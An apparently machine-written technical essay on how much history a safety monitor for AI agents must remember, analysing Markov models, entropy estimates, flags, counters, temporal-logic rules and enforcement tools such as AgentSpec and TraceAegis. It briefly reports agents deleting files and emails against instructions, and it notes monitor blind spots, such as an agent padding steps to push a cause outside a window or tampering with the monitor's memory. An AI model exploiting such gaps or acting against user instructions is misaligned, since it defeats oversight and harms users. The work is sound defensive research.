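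In general, the number of links grows with the logarithm of the distance d, so the correlation falls roughly as d^(−0.64) instead of 0.8^d. This power law eventually falls far more slowly than any exponential. Henry Lin and Max Tegmark drew this contrast between Markov processes and hierarchical grammars, which generate text by splitting larger units into smaller ones. The exponential result requires a chain that has finitely many states, can get from any state to any other, and isn't locked into a fixed cycle. A permanent status such as "protected" breaks the second condition because the chain can't leave it.

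If agent traces do have this nested structure, a first-order chain will underestimate how strongly distant steps are related. Even then, a correlation of 0.012 is too weak to judge a single run, so a monitor would do better to record the top-level decision directly than to infer it from later low-level steps.

### Why a short memory predicts well on average

A bound on mutual information explains why models with little memory often predict the next step well. Suppose everything before some point shares at most I bits with everything after it, and a predictor forgets everything before that point. By the chain rule for mutual information, what the forgotten past could have added to predicting the first step, then the second given the first, and so on through step ℓ, totals at most I bits. The average loss is therefore at most I/ℓ bits per step.

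If the only relevant fact in the past is whether a backup exists, the mutual information I between past and future is at most 1 bit. Over 50 steps, forgetting that fact adds an average of at most 0.02 bits per step to the prediction error. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Vatsal Sharan and co-authors) shows that a model using only about the last I/ε steps can come within ε, on average, of one that uses the full history.

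A small average loss per step can hide a monitor's failure at an important step. Suppose a monitor gives a verdict on every step of a 200-step run with one deletion. The correct verdict on the deletion depends on whether a backup exists at that point, and one does in half of all runs. Without the backup's status, the monitor loses one bit at the deletion and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss is 1/200 = 0.005 bits per step, which looks negligible, but it does no better than chance at the only step where the verdict was in doubt.

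### What the entropy figures show

Cho and colleagues provide the best evidence that agents need little memory. They estimated the entropy of the next activity given the last k activities, where k is the model's order. This entropy is the average surprise that would remain if the model's probabilities were correct.

| Dataset | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
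| SWE-smith | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

They conclude that an agent's next action depends mostly on the action just before it. The two coding datasets seem to support this, since a third step of context adds almost nothing.

But much of this pattern probably arises because actions and results more or less alternate in the SWE-agent data. When an order-1 model predicts the next action, its only context is that a result has just arrived. Knowing whether an action or a result comes next lowers the entropy by about 1 bit per step, which is nearly the whole fall from 2.16 to 1.06. Order 2 adds the previous action, and the entropy falls by another quarter. The third step back is just another result message, so it could hardly have helped. A model would need order 4 to include one more action. The same applies to SWE-smith.

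The Mind2Web figures show how rough the estimates are. The estimated entropy rises from 0.74 bits at order 1 to 0.79 at order 2, but the true entropy can't rise, because extra context can't make the best prediction worse. The errors in these two estimates must therefore add up to at least 0.05 bits, so a difference of 0.01 bits is weak evidence.

Even perfect entropy estimates at orders 2 and 3 would be weak evidence about order 40. Consider a sequence that begins with 40 fair coin tosses and then repeats them forever. Someone who sees only the last 39 symbols can't predict the next one better than chance, so the entropy of the next symbol is 1 bit at every order from 0 to 39 and drops to zero at order 40. Agents are unlikely to be this extreme, but an entropy curve that is flat at low orders is compatible with a strong dependence further back.

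### What longer memory adds in practice

Cho and colleagues also trained models that can use more of the trace. On SWE-agent, the first-order state model had a cross-entropy of 1.071 bits per step. Their best state-based model, which also used the last seven activities, reached 0.686. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order and carries a memory forward, reached 0.507 with a context of up to 50 steps, and a small Transformer reached 0.539.

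The paper claims that both networks are within 0.05 bits of the best state-based model on every shared dataset. That is true of SWE-smith, where the LSTM scored 0.439 and the state-based model 0.460. But on SWE-agent the gap is 0.179 bits for the LSTM and 0.147 for the Transformer. The paper acknowledges one larger gap, on the airline data, but the figure it uses there for the state-based model (0.755) is the one it reports elsewhere for Mind2Web, which looks like a mix-up.

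The SWE-agent comparison is also uneven, because the networks were tested on a single split of the data, while the state-based result averages five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation. This difference could explain some of the gap. Settling the question would require running all the models on the same splits and limiting the LSTM's context to 1, 3, 7 and then 50 steps. If its score kept improving as the context grew, the distant steps would be adding useful information.

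In the paper's accuracy figures, the first-order state model predicted the next activity correctly on 65.7% of SWE-agent's held-out steps, and the LSTM on 85.0%. Both test sets have 22,288 steps, so they are probably the same set. The LSTM was also more accurate on the telecom data (81.2% against 61.8%), the airline data (79.6% against 69.2%) and the retail data (80.7% against 72.6%). On SWE-smith the state model reportedly scored 100% and the LSTM 85.8%, but the state model there probably used coarser labels, since always guessing the most common label was right exactly half the time.

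These results suggest that the current state leaves out a fair amount of useful information about what the agent will do next. They don't show how far back in the agent's history that information lies, since the LSTM may have gained most of its advantage from the previous two or three actions.

For predicting failure, as mentioned earlier, mean AUROC dropped by 0.021 when the surprise features used the last two activities instead of one. This is evidence against adding one more step of context to these particular features. The reason may again be too few observations per context, since 24 activities make 24² = 576 possible pairs. But two steps is still short range, so the result can't show what a memory of something 40 steps back would add.

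The neural failure predictors of Cho and colleagues can't show it either, because they never received the steps in order. The LSTM did, but it predicted only the next activity, not failure.

The monitor that uses only the last k moves of a run is the closest thing to a test of memory for failure prediction. On SWE-agent, its AUROC was 0.693 with two moves, 0.746 with three, 0.771 with five and 0.825 with ten. On SWE-smith, it rose more slowly, from 0.540 to 0.590. AUROC was still rising at ten moves, the longest window reported in the paper.

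The curve could rise even if the monitor doesn't need to remember earlier events, because ten moves give a better estimate than two of how often the agent repeats itself. One could test this by shuffling the first seven moves and keeping the last three in place. If the AUROC stayed at 0.825, the monitor would be using the earlier moves only as extra observations, regardless of their order.

### Comparing first- and second-order models

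The standard test for missing memory fits a first-order and a second-order Markov model to the same traces and asks whether the better fit justifies the extra complexity. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) does this by charging for every free probability in the model:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁).

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the two fitted models assign to the data, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of free probabilities in each model. A positive result favours the first-order model.

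For the tidying agent's three activities, ignoring the start and end of a run, the first-order model has 3 × 2 = 6 free probabilities and the second-order model has 9 × 2 = 18. The longer memory therefore has to improve the log-likelihood by more than 12. Suppose a careful agent makes 400 checks, 100 of them straight after a backup. It deletes files after 70 of those 100 checks and after only 30 of the other 300. The first-order model uses the overall rate of 1/4 for every check, and its log-likelihood for these decisions is about −224.9. The second-order model uses 0.7 and 0.1, and reaches about −158.6. The improvement is 66.3, so even if the second-order model fits no better elsewhere,

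ΔAIC = −132.6 + 24 = −108.6,

and the test rejects the first-order model.

The careless agent described earlier, which deletes at the same rate with or without a backup, would usually pass the same test, so a pass doesn't mean that a monitor can safely discard the agent's history.

The figures from Cho and colleagues allow a rough version of this test for SWE-agent. Over roughly 100,000 training steps, the fall from 1.06 to 0.80 bits raises the log-likelihood by about 18,000. With 24 activities, a second-order model has at most about 12,700 extra probabilities, so AIC would clearly reject the first-order model. But the same extra step of context made failure prediction slightly less accurate, so memory can improve predictions of behaviour without improving failure detection.

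The test also becomes impractical at longer distances. A model of order 40 with only three activities has 3⁴⁰ possible contexts, about 12 billion billion, which is too many to estimate its probabilities from any collection of traces.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) builds this comparison into TraceToChain, a program that fits a Markov chain to agent traces to estimate the agents' reliability. The program groups similar steps into states, counts the moves between them and adds two final states for success and failure. It accepts the fitted chain only if the chain passes two checks. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares how long successful runs took with how long the chain predicts, and AIC compares the first-order model with the second-order one.

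The simulations show why one check is not enough. The program correctly accepted all 30 sets of 300 traces from a true first-order chain. Of 15 sets from a second-order chain, the completion-time test rejected none and AIC rejected all, with ΔAIC between −1,540 and −1,310. Completion time does not record which path a run took. For example, the tidying agent's acceptable and unacceptable runs both take five steps, so the completion-time test would not tell them apart.

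These results are convincing for the completion-time test, but they cover only one easy case for AIC, in which the simulated dependence was strong and reached back just two steps. Even a perfect score on 15 sets is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 18%, at 95% confidence.

The program also accepted the chain for all seven agent frameworks in the study. However, it had generated the traces for this test from the fitted chains, so, as the paper states, the result checks internal consistency and not whether real agents are Markov. A further test on separate halves of controlled, synthetic data found close agreement, with a maximum error of 0.053 in the predicted share of runs that succeed by a given step. But the paper's reported measures for this test are also based on completion times, and that kind of check missed every second-order set in the simulation. The paper leaves testing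 on raw traces from real benchmarks to future work.

### Changing one distant event

A more direct test is to change only the distant event and see whether the monitor's score changes. For example, in one run the tidying agent makes a backup at step 2 and deletes files at step 42. In a copy of that run, step 2 is another check instead of the backup, and every other step is the same. The original run passes and the copy fails. The tester runs the monitor on both and records which gets the higher risk score.

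Over many such pairs, a monitor with the necessary memory should give the failing run the higher score nearly every time. A monitor that has lost the event will do so half the time, counting ties as half. Repeating the test with the backup 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps before the deletion would show how far back the monitor's memory reaches, which an average AUROC over a benchmark can't show.

If the backup run always has one more backup than the other run in its pair, a monitor can pass by counting backups, without remembering whether one came before the deletion. Moving the backup to after the deletion in the other run keeps these counts equal, and swapping whole loops, as in the earlier examples, also keeps the counts of adjacent pairs equal. The later messages must make sense in both runs, so no folder listing before the deletion can show the backup copy.

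As a control, the tester can also change an early step in a way that doesn't affect the verdict, such as by swapping the order in which the agent checks two folders. If the monitor's score changes just as much, the monitor is reacting to any edit and not to the missing backup.

The test also needs enough pairs. A monitor that ranks 55 out of 100 pairs correctly may be performing at chance, which gives anything from about 40 to 60 correct. Reliably telling a true rate of 55% from 50% takes about 800 pairs. But a monitor that remembers the backup should score close to 100%, and a few dozen pairs would be enough to show that.

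When editing traces isn't practical, recorded runs offer a weaker version of the test. The idea is to compare runs that the monitor considers equally risky. Let F be the monitor's features, E the early event and V the verdict. The information that the monitor is missing about the verdict is

H(V | F) − H(V | F, E),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Take the tidying agent's runs with one backup and three deletions, each between checks. Three-quarters of them break the rule, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which loop came first removes all of it, so the monitor is missing 0.81 bits.

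With real data, a researcher could take all runs with a risk score near 0.3 and split them by whether the agent made an early backup. If 50% of the runs without a backup fail and 10% of the runs with one do, the score is missing information that matters for predicting failure. If both groups fail 30% of the time, knowing about the backup doesn't improve the prediction, at least for those runs.

This comparison can mislead when the groups differ in other ways. Agents may skip the backup more often on hard tasks, and those tasks may fail for unrelated reasons. Matched runs avoid this problem because the tester holds everything except the event fixed. Both versions, though, require the tester to suspect a particular event in advance. A test that varies only backups won't show that the monitor has also failed to retain an instruction to wait.

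## What a monitor has to remember

One bit of memory is enough to enforce the backup rule, but some rules need more. A monitor needs a running total to enforce a spending limit, and a list of files to check that every deleted file has its own backup. More memory lets a monitor catch more failures, but it also creates more states, so a detector that learns from past runs has fewer observations of each. A monitor that applies a fixed rule doesn't learn from its states, so for it the extra memory mainly means more storage and computing time, usually not much of either.

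### Windows

A window keeps only the most recent steps, so a monitor needs a window of 41 steps to cover both a backup at step 2 and a deletion at step 42. Storing these steps takes little memory. Recording one of 24 activities takes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, so the whole window takes about 190 bits, or 24 bytes.

The difficulty is the number of possible windows. With the 24 activities of the SWE-agent data, there are 24⁵ = 7,962,624 possible five-step windows, and the training runs contain only about 100,000 steps. Even if no window repeated, the runs would cover little more than 1% of the possibilities. Many of the other windows would never occur in practice, but a detector can't distinguish those from windows that could occur but are missing from the training runs. However long the window is, the agent can push the cause of a failure outside it by running a few more checks.

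Computer security researchers ran into this problem with stide, an intrusion detector from the University of New Mexico. Stide reads a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system. It stores every window of calls that occurs in normal runs, then flags any new window in later runs. In the researchers' data, stide detected every attack only when the windows were at least six calls long, but nobody knew why six was the minimum.

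Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, traced the need for a window of six calls to one sequence in one attack: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. The full sequence never occurred in normal runs, but every shorter piece of it did, so a window of five calls contained nothing unfamiliar. A window of two would have been enough for each of the ten other attack traces they list. They also inserted artificial anomalies of two to nine symbols into synthetic data, and stide detected each one only when its window was at least as long as the anomaly.

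A detector based on Markov probabilities found the same anomalies even with a window of two, because it responds to rare pieces and Tan and Maxion had built the anomalies from them. It would not have this advantage with the tidying agent, whose unacceptable run consists entirely of common moves.

Tan and Maxion also give a reason to be careful with entropy. Other researchers had suggested that six was the right length because the next call becomes almost perfectly predictable at about that point. Tan and Maxion obtained a similar curve from 100,000 random symbols, which are unpredictable. With 53 different symbols, there are about 418 million possible sequences of five, so almost every such sequence in the data occurs only once, and the symbol after it appears perfectly predictable. An entropy curve may therefore fall to zero only because there are too few data for sequences to repeat.

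The paper leaves open whether the six-call sequence came from the attack itself or from a shortage of normal data. It claims that an overlong window uses more computing power but doesn't reduce accuracy. That seems too optimistic for agents. Most SWE-agent runs follow a unique sequence of activities, so a detector like stide with a long window would flag many good runs.

### Flags

A flag records whether something has happened. The tidying agent's flag starts as "no" and changes to "yes" at the first backup. Nothing the agent does later changes it back, so the flag works equally well one step or a thousand steps after the backup.

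Adding this flag to the 25-state SWE-agent machine gives at most 50 states, because each state splits into one version before the backup and one after it. The average number of observations per state falls from about 4,000 to about 2,000, which makes the typical error of an estimated probability about 41% larger. This increase is small compared with the one a long window would cause.

Every further flag doubles the number of states, so ten flags would give up to 25 × 2¹⁰ = 25,600 states, with about four observations each. A designer can avoid this growth by leaving the flags out of the statistical model and checking each rule separately. Ten separate checks need only ten bits of memory and no training data.

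A flag can't record how often something happened, which file it involved or whether it's still true. If the agent backs up a folder, edits the files for an hour and then deletes them, the flag is still "yes", although the backup doesn't contain the edits.

### Counters and stacks

A counter catches failures that depend on a total. The agent in the earlier example verifies email addresses at 2.50 each, so a limit of 1,000 allows 400 verifications. The monitor has to distinguish every count from 0 to 400, plus "over the limit". These 402 values fit in nine bits, but adding them to a machine with 25 states would give up to 10,050 states. If the fees varied, the monitor would also have to read each amount, because the label "verify" doesn't contain it.

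Counters can enforce deadlines too. An agent that renames its account might have to restore the name within 20 steps, and a counter that starts at the renaming is enough to check this.

A counter doesn't record the order in which jobs start. Suppose an agent runs two kinds of job, A and B. Either can start inside the other, and the inner one must finish first. The agent has to finish B next after "start A, start B", but A next after "start B, start A". Both histories leave one job of each kind open, so the counts are equal and don't determine which job should finish first.

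A stack solves this by storing the open jobs in the order they started. Starting a job adds it to the top, and only the job on top may finish. The number of states needed depends on how deeply the jobs nest. With two kinds of job, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible stacks of depth ten, and no finite number of states is enough for unlimited depth. A designer could set a maximum depth and have the monitor raise an alarm when the stack exceeds it.

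A stack also discards each job when it ends. If an inner job reads a confidential file and then finishes, the stack keeps no record of the read, so a monitor with only a stack can't enforce a rule against sending messages after reading the file. A simple flag set when the job reads the file would be enough to enforce that rule.

### Stored values

Some rules concern particular items, so the monitor has to store which ones. For example, to check that the agent has backed up the specific file it is about to delete, the monitor can keep a set of the files in each backup and look up each file before the agent deletes it.

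If the monitor starts with a list of 1,000 files, it needs one bit for each, or 125 bytes in total. For the 48,218 files that the coding agent in TechRadar's report wrongly deleted, it would need about 6 kilobytes. Storing the file names would take more, but still very little for a modern computer. However, even 1,000 bits have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, which is too many to use as states in a machine that learns from past runs.

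That incident also shows how a list can fail. The agent reached the developer's files through links in a test folder, so the same file could have had two paths. A monitor that compares paths would have to resolve the links first, or it might treat one file as two. It would also fail to detect that a backup was out of date or damaged, unless it stored something like a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents.

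### Turning a rule into memory

Past-time temporal logic is a notation for rules about what has already happened. In this notation, the backup rule is

always (delete → once backup).

The arrow means that whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true as well. "Once backup" is true if a backup is happening now or happened at any earlier step. This seems to require the whole history, but the monitor can update it from its previous value:

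once(t) = backup(t) or once(t − 1), with once(0) = false.

This is the flag described above. Here is how it works on the two five-step runs with identical features:

| Step | Acceptable run | Once backup? | Unacceptable run | Once backup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | check | no | check | no |
| 2 | backup | yes | delete | no (violation) |
| 3 | check | yes | check | no |
| 4 | delete | yes (allowed) | backup | yes |
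| 5 | check | yes | check | yes |

The flag has the same value at the end of both runs, but the monitor can tell the runs apart because it reads the flag at the moment of deletion. If it gives its verdict only at the end, it must also record that a violation occurred.

Permissions need a different operator, because a user can withdraw them. The rule is that the agent may delete only if the user has granted permission and has not revoked it since. The update is

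since(t) = grant(t) or (not revoke(t) and since(t − 1)), with since(0) = false.

In the run "check, grant, delete, revoke, check, delete", the values are no, yes, yes, no, no, no. The first deletion is allowed and the second is a violation. "Once grant" would have allowed the second deletion too.

Summer Yue told her agent not to act until she said so, and she never did. A monitor with one bit recording whether she had given permission would have kept it at "no" and flagged the first deleted email, however many steps had passed since her instruction. Compacting the agent's history would not have changed this, provided the bit was stored outside that history.

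The same operator deals with outdated backups if an edit counts as a revocation. A deletion is then acceptable only if the agent has made a backup and has not edited the files since.

Each "once" or "since" takes one bit, so a rule with m of them needs at most 2ᵐ memory states. The work per step is the same at step 10 and at step 10,000. Another operator, "previously", gives the value from the step before, and a chain of 40 of these acts as a window. Nested jobs of unlimited depth still need a stack. A rule about individual files needs its own bit for each file f:

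for every f, always (delete(f) → once backup(f)).

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that can stop an agent can do more than one that only raises an alarm, but it can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. Every violation of a safety property becomes definite at a particular step.

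The backup rule is a safety property, but the rule that an agent must eventually restore its account name isn't, because an agent that hasn't restored it yet still could. A designer can replace that rule with one that forbids the agent from declaring itself finished until it has restored the name. The monitor can enforce this by blocking the final step. However, it can't make the agent restore the name, and the run may end anyway when the budget runs out. Schneider gives a similar example, in which a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except deliver after a customer pays, but can't force the delivery.

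He represents such a monitor as a security automaton, which has a set of states and a list of permitted moves. The monitor stops the program if its next step matches no permitted move. His simplest example forbids sending messages after reading a file. It has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no move for sending. The backup rule also needs two states, with deletion permitted only in the second.

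Monitors of this kind can't even enforce every safety property. They can't enforce a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. They can enforce the rule if the limit is a number of execution steps. The robot that must not leave a lit stove for more than ten minutes raises the same problem. The monitor has to call the robot back or turn off the stove before the tenth minute, because by then it is too late.

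Schneider's automata can have infinitely many states. Some rules need this, such as the rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, since that sum can grow without limit. He expected real policies to need only modest storage, as most of the rules above do.

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) examines what a monitor can enforce if it stores only which events have occurred, without their order or number. Such a monitor needs one bit per activity, or 24 bits for SWE-agent. That is enough to enforce the backup rule and the "Chinese Wall" rule for consultants, which bars anyone who has seen one company's data from opening a competitor's.

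Storing the set of steps taken so far isn't enough to enforce every rule about order. Suppose a rule allows only the sequences a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c. After the first two steps of either, the stored set is {a, b}. The monitor has to allow c next in the first case and d in the second, but it can't tell them apart, so it has to allow both. As a result, it also accepts a, b, d, c, which the rule forbids.

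Fong extends the idea by letting the monitor erase events from the set. An edit can then erase the backup event, as in the "since" rule. But two activities have only four possible sets and eight possible sequences of three steps, so some sequences must share a set, and the monitor still can't enforce a rule that treats them differently.

Stacks and sets can't be ranked on a single scale of memory, because each can enforce rules that the other can't. Suppose an agent may not delete anything while a review is open. After the first review, the set contains both "start review" and "finish review", so the start of a second review adds nothing new and the monitor can't detect that a review is open. A stack could enforce this rule. But only the set could enforce a ban on deletions once any review has taken place, because a stack discards each review when it ends.

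Fong also warns that the choice of labels affects these comparisons. If every activity's label includes its step number, a set of activities contains the full ordered history, and the monitor can enforce anything that a monitor with full memory can. Designers can therefore put some of the memory into the labels, but they still have to store it.

Chamseddine Talhi and co-authors studied monitors they call bounded history automata, which can store only a limited amount of history, and classified rules by whether these monitors can enforce them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that a monitor with k bits of memory can't enforce a rule that requires it to distinguish more than 2ᵏ classes of history.

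### Rules for language-model agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) applies this kind of enforcement to agents built on language models. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the language model reconsider.

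They define a check before an action as one that uses the current state and the planned action. It can enforce the backup rule only if the state records the backup or the check's code searches the earlier steps. Even a simple rule may need some memory. In another example, a robot fills a mug with water, picks it up, finds a laptop and pours. The command "pour" doesn't name a target, so the check has to identify the laptop as the target from the state or the previous step.

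The paper tests hand-written rules on an agent that runs code, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. In two categories, the code did not contain the intended flaw. Leaving those out raises the figure to 91%, which is probably the basis for the paper's claim of over 90%. Of the 31 unflagged cases that remain, 22 were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities.

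Reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, about 17%. That share could be higher or lower on ordinary tasks, because every instruction in the test was risky. The researchers also wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the detection rate is weak evidence of how well the rules would catch risks nobody anticipated.

In the household test, the agent without rules carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules, it carried out none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In driving, the rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios, though that is a small sample.

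The checks are fast. Evaluating them took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs lasted about 25 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the household agent, whose runs lasted about 10 seconds. Asking the user takes far longer, so false alarms probably delay the agent more than computation does.

Wang and Wei, whose team includes all three people who wrote AgentSpec, criticise such rules as reactive. A rule against collisions is of little use once a collision is unavoidable. Their own predictive monitor adds less than 50 milliseconds of delay for household agents and about 100 for driving. The criticism is fair for moving cars and lit stoves, but it applies less to the backup rule. The agent can still make a backup just before it deletes the files, so a monitor that blocks the deletion acts in time without predicting anything.

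### Knowing the rule and recognising its events

The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to know the rule in advance, and the monitor has to recognise the relevant events in an agent's commands and messages. A flag for backups doesn't help if the danger turns out to be a link to another folder. The backup rule also fails if the agent deletes files in a way the monitor doesn't recognise as deletion.

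Schneider recognised the second difficulty long before language-model agents existed. His rule against sending messages works only if the designer has identified every way to send one, including those hidden deep in the system. A coding agent also has many ways to destroy a file. It can run a delete command, write a short program to remove the file, overwrite it or restore an old version of the whole project. One of AgentSpec's suggested checks looks for a particular delete command in the agent's code and would miss most of these.

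Recognition errors are particularly harmful for a flag because they last. Suppose a monitor wrongly takes an ordinary step for a backup 1% of the time. After 40 ordinary steps, the chance that the flag is wrongly set is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33.

From then on, the monitor allows every deletion. If it misses a real backup instead, it raises a false alarm at every deletion until it detects another backup.

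One remedy is to check the environment again at the critical moment. Before a deletion, the monitor can confirm that the copies are in the backup folder, so it doesn't need to remember the backup. This works for files, accounts and database records, but usually not for a user's instructions, which may exist only in the conversation.

A designer can also limit the ways an agent can act. If the agent can delete files only through one tool, the monitor has only one kind of deletion event to recognise, and the tool can report exactly which files it deletes. The agent must not be able to bypass the tool or change the monitor's memory, which it might be able to do if it can run arbitrary commands on the same computer.

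The monitor can also treat every command that might change a file as a deletion, and count a copy as a backup only if it has verified the copy. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but blocks some acceptable behaviour.

A broad rule can even catch a planted instruction without interpreting it. One of Fong's examples is the low-water-mark policy. A program's trust level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read, and the program can't change anything above that level. In the earlier example of the text file that tells the tidying agent to remove the archive, the agent's trust level would fall at step 3, and the monitor would block the deletion at step 40. But it would also block all the agent's legitimate deletions of trusted files after step 3. An agent that reads web pages could soon do little without asking the user.

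A few rules can sometimes cover many cases. In the AgentSpec tests, 12 rules covered 250 household hazards, and one rule about pouring prevented 96 of them. But benchmark cases tend to follow a pattern, so real households are likely to need more rules.

A language model can write some of the rules too. The AgentSpec team gave OpenAI's o1 model a tenth of the risky code and household cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky code. For driving, where the model had no examples, the rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. The household result is harder to interpret because the team reports 95.56% as both the share of risky cases stopped and the precision, but reports recall as 70.96%. If the recall figure is right, the rules missed about 29% of the hazards.

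Some rules recognised only the sensitive files that appeared in the examples. Another banned all pouring, including onto a houseplant. Two others did not detect that a candle was lit or that a kettle contained wine. An earlier step can establish either fact, so these two errors may partly be failures of memory, although the researchers attribute them to missing checks and complex object properties.

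Software can also look for useful distinctions in recorded runs. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds states from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has written any files. It picks the questions that best predict which tool the agent will use next. The developer still chooses which facts to record, but doesn't have to decide how to divide them into states.

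Like Alergia, though, nothing would make the program track the careless tidying agent's backup. In a test with 1,000 normal runs and 1,000 altered ones, it detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the balance. Koohestani and colleagues attribute the false alarms to overly general states, and they had not yet finished the part of the program that would refine those states.

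Instructions from users remain the hardest case, because nobody can write a rule for them before the conversation begins. A language model could translate an instruction such as Yue's into a "since" rule when it arrives, and the user could confirm the translation. The monitor would then interpret the original message only once, but it would still have to recognise later approvals and revocations. It could easily mistake a vague reply such as "looks good" for permission to delete.

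## Summaries of history: hierarchies and learned memory

If nobody has written a rule, the designer of a monitor doesn't know in advance which facts about the past will matter, so a program has to learn from recorded runs what to keep. One common approach is to build a hierarchy, which can mean two things. A hierarchy of labels sorts activities into broader classes, so that listing a folder and opening a file might both count as "inspecting". A hierarchy in time divides a run into phases and passes a summary of each phase to the next, which adds memory that a hierarchy of labels doesn't provide.

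### Broader labels

A broad label depends only on the activity it replaces. If two runs contain the same activities and the same adjacent pairs, then after any regrouping they also contain the same labels and the same adjacent pairs of labels. This holds for the tidying agent's two five-step runs, however a designer groups its three activities.

Cho and colleagues chose their groups with the information bottleneck, a method that looks for simple groups that still reveal the outcome. Let A be the activity at a step, C its group and Y the outcome of the run. The method minimises

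I(C; A) − β I(C; Y).

The first term measures how much detail the groups keep, the second measures how much information they carry about the outcome, and β sets the balance between the two.

Suppose an agent lists, opens, edits and deletes files equally often. Failing runs account for 20% of listing steps and 20% of opening steps, but 60% of editing steps and 60% of deleting steps. Grouping listing with opening and editing with deleting reduces the detail from 2 bits to 1 without losing any information about the outcome. Grouping listing with editing and opening with deleting also leaves 1 bit, but failing runs then account for 40% of the steps in each group, so knowing the group gives no information about the outcome.

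Cho and colleagues applied the method twice, first to sort activities into larger states and then to sort those states into "phases". These phases are groups of labels, not stretches of time, so an edit belongs to the same phase whether it is the first step of the run or the last.

Across eight datasets, the groups raised the mean AUROC from 0.679, for plain activity counts, to 0.722. Much of this came from ATBench, which gained 0.143. The other seven datasets gained an average of 0.030, and SWE-agent gained nothing. Since grouping can't add information, it probably made the activity counts easier for a simple classifier to use. The paper reports the best number of groups and β for each dataset. If these settings were picked on the held-out runs, the true gain is smaller.

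On five of the eight datasets, the best β was 1 or less. At those values, the formula never scores several groups better than a single group containing everything, because a group can't contain more information about the outcome than about the activity. The gain on those datasets must therefore depend heavily on the number of groups the researchers imposed.

### Phases that pass a summary forward

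In a hierarchy in time, the summary after phase j depends on the previous summary as well as on the new steps:

mⱼ = u(mⱼ₋₁, steps in phase j).

In the run where the tidying agent makes a backup at step 2 and deletes files at step 42, phases of ten steps put the backup in phase 1 and the deletion in phase 5. The distance between them falls from 40 steps to four phases. This helps only if the summary of phase 1 mentions the backup, and a summary such as "Ten steps, one file operation, no errors" would be accurate but leave it out.

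For the backup rule, each phase's summary must record whether a backup came first, a deletion came first, or neither occurred. The first phase containing either event decides the verdict on the whole run. Counts are not enough, because a phase with one backup and one deletion could be acceptable or not, depending on which came first. Recording one of the three values takes about 1.6 bits per phase, and a program can compute the values for all phases in parallel.

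A monitor is also more likely to retain an early fact if it stores a separate summary of each phase than if it rewrites a single running summary after every phase. Suppose a language model writes the summaries and has a 95% chance of keeping the fact about the backup each time. After ten rewrites of a running summary, the chance that the fact remains is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With separate summaries, the fact only has to be kept once, so the chance stays at 95%.

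*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns from normal runs what to check. It uses only the log of tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order. The paper's example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent looks up symptom keywords with one tool, analyses the patient's description with another, and then calls a tool for each suitable department.

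The program assigns each tool a level, with the keyword tool at level 1, the analysis tool at level 2, and all the departments at level 3. A tool may directly trigger only tools on the next level, and tools on the same level may run in any order. The program then cuts the runs into short units that follow the levels, such as "keywords, analysis, orthopaedics", and derives conditions that the units should meet.

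A new run has to pass a structural check on the order of its calls and a semantic check on their content. A run that calls the orthopaedics tool before the keyword tool fails the structural check. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows the usual order but fails the semantic check.

If every normal run of the tidying agent made its backup first, such a program could learn the right order without anyone writing the rule. But suppose some normal runs tidy two folders in turn: back up A, delete from A, back up B, delete from B. The deletion from A comes before the backup of B, so the program might put both tools on the same level and accept them in either order. Liu and colleagues require that new data never invalidate a relation the program has already found, so later runs wouldn't correct the mistake. To avoid it, the program would have to record which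 folder each call concerned.

The researchers tested the program on a healthcare agent and a procurement agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. It reached an F1 of 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for procurement, whereas flagging every run in the full set would give about 0.32. These are strong results, but the researchers designed the abnormal runs to break either the order or the meaning of the calls, which are the two things the program checks. As more independent evidence, they report that it also detected attacks by a technology company's red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses.

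### Splitting states that are too coarse

Another approach is to start with coarse states and split them only where they cause trouble. The TriCEGAR program of Koohestani and colleagues is meant to do this through counterexample-guided refinement. A model checker searches the model for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the program looks for that path in the recorded runs. A path that no run supports may exist only because the model merged different situations, so the program splits the state responsible.

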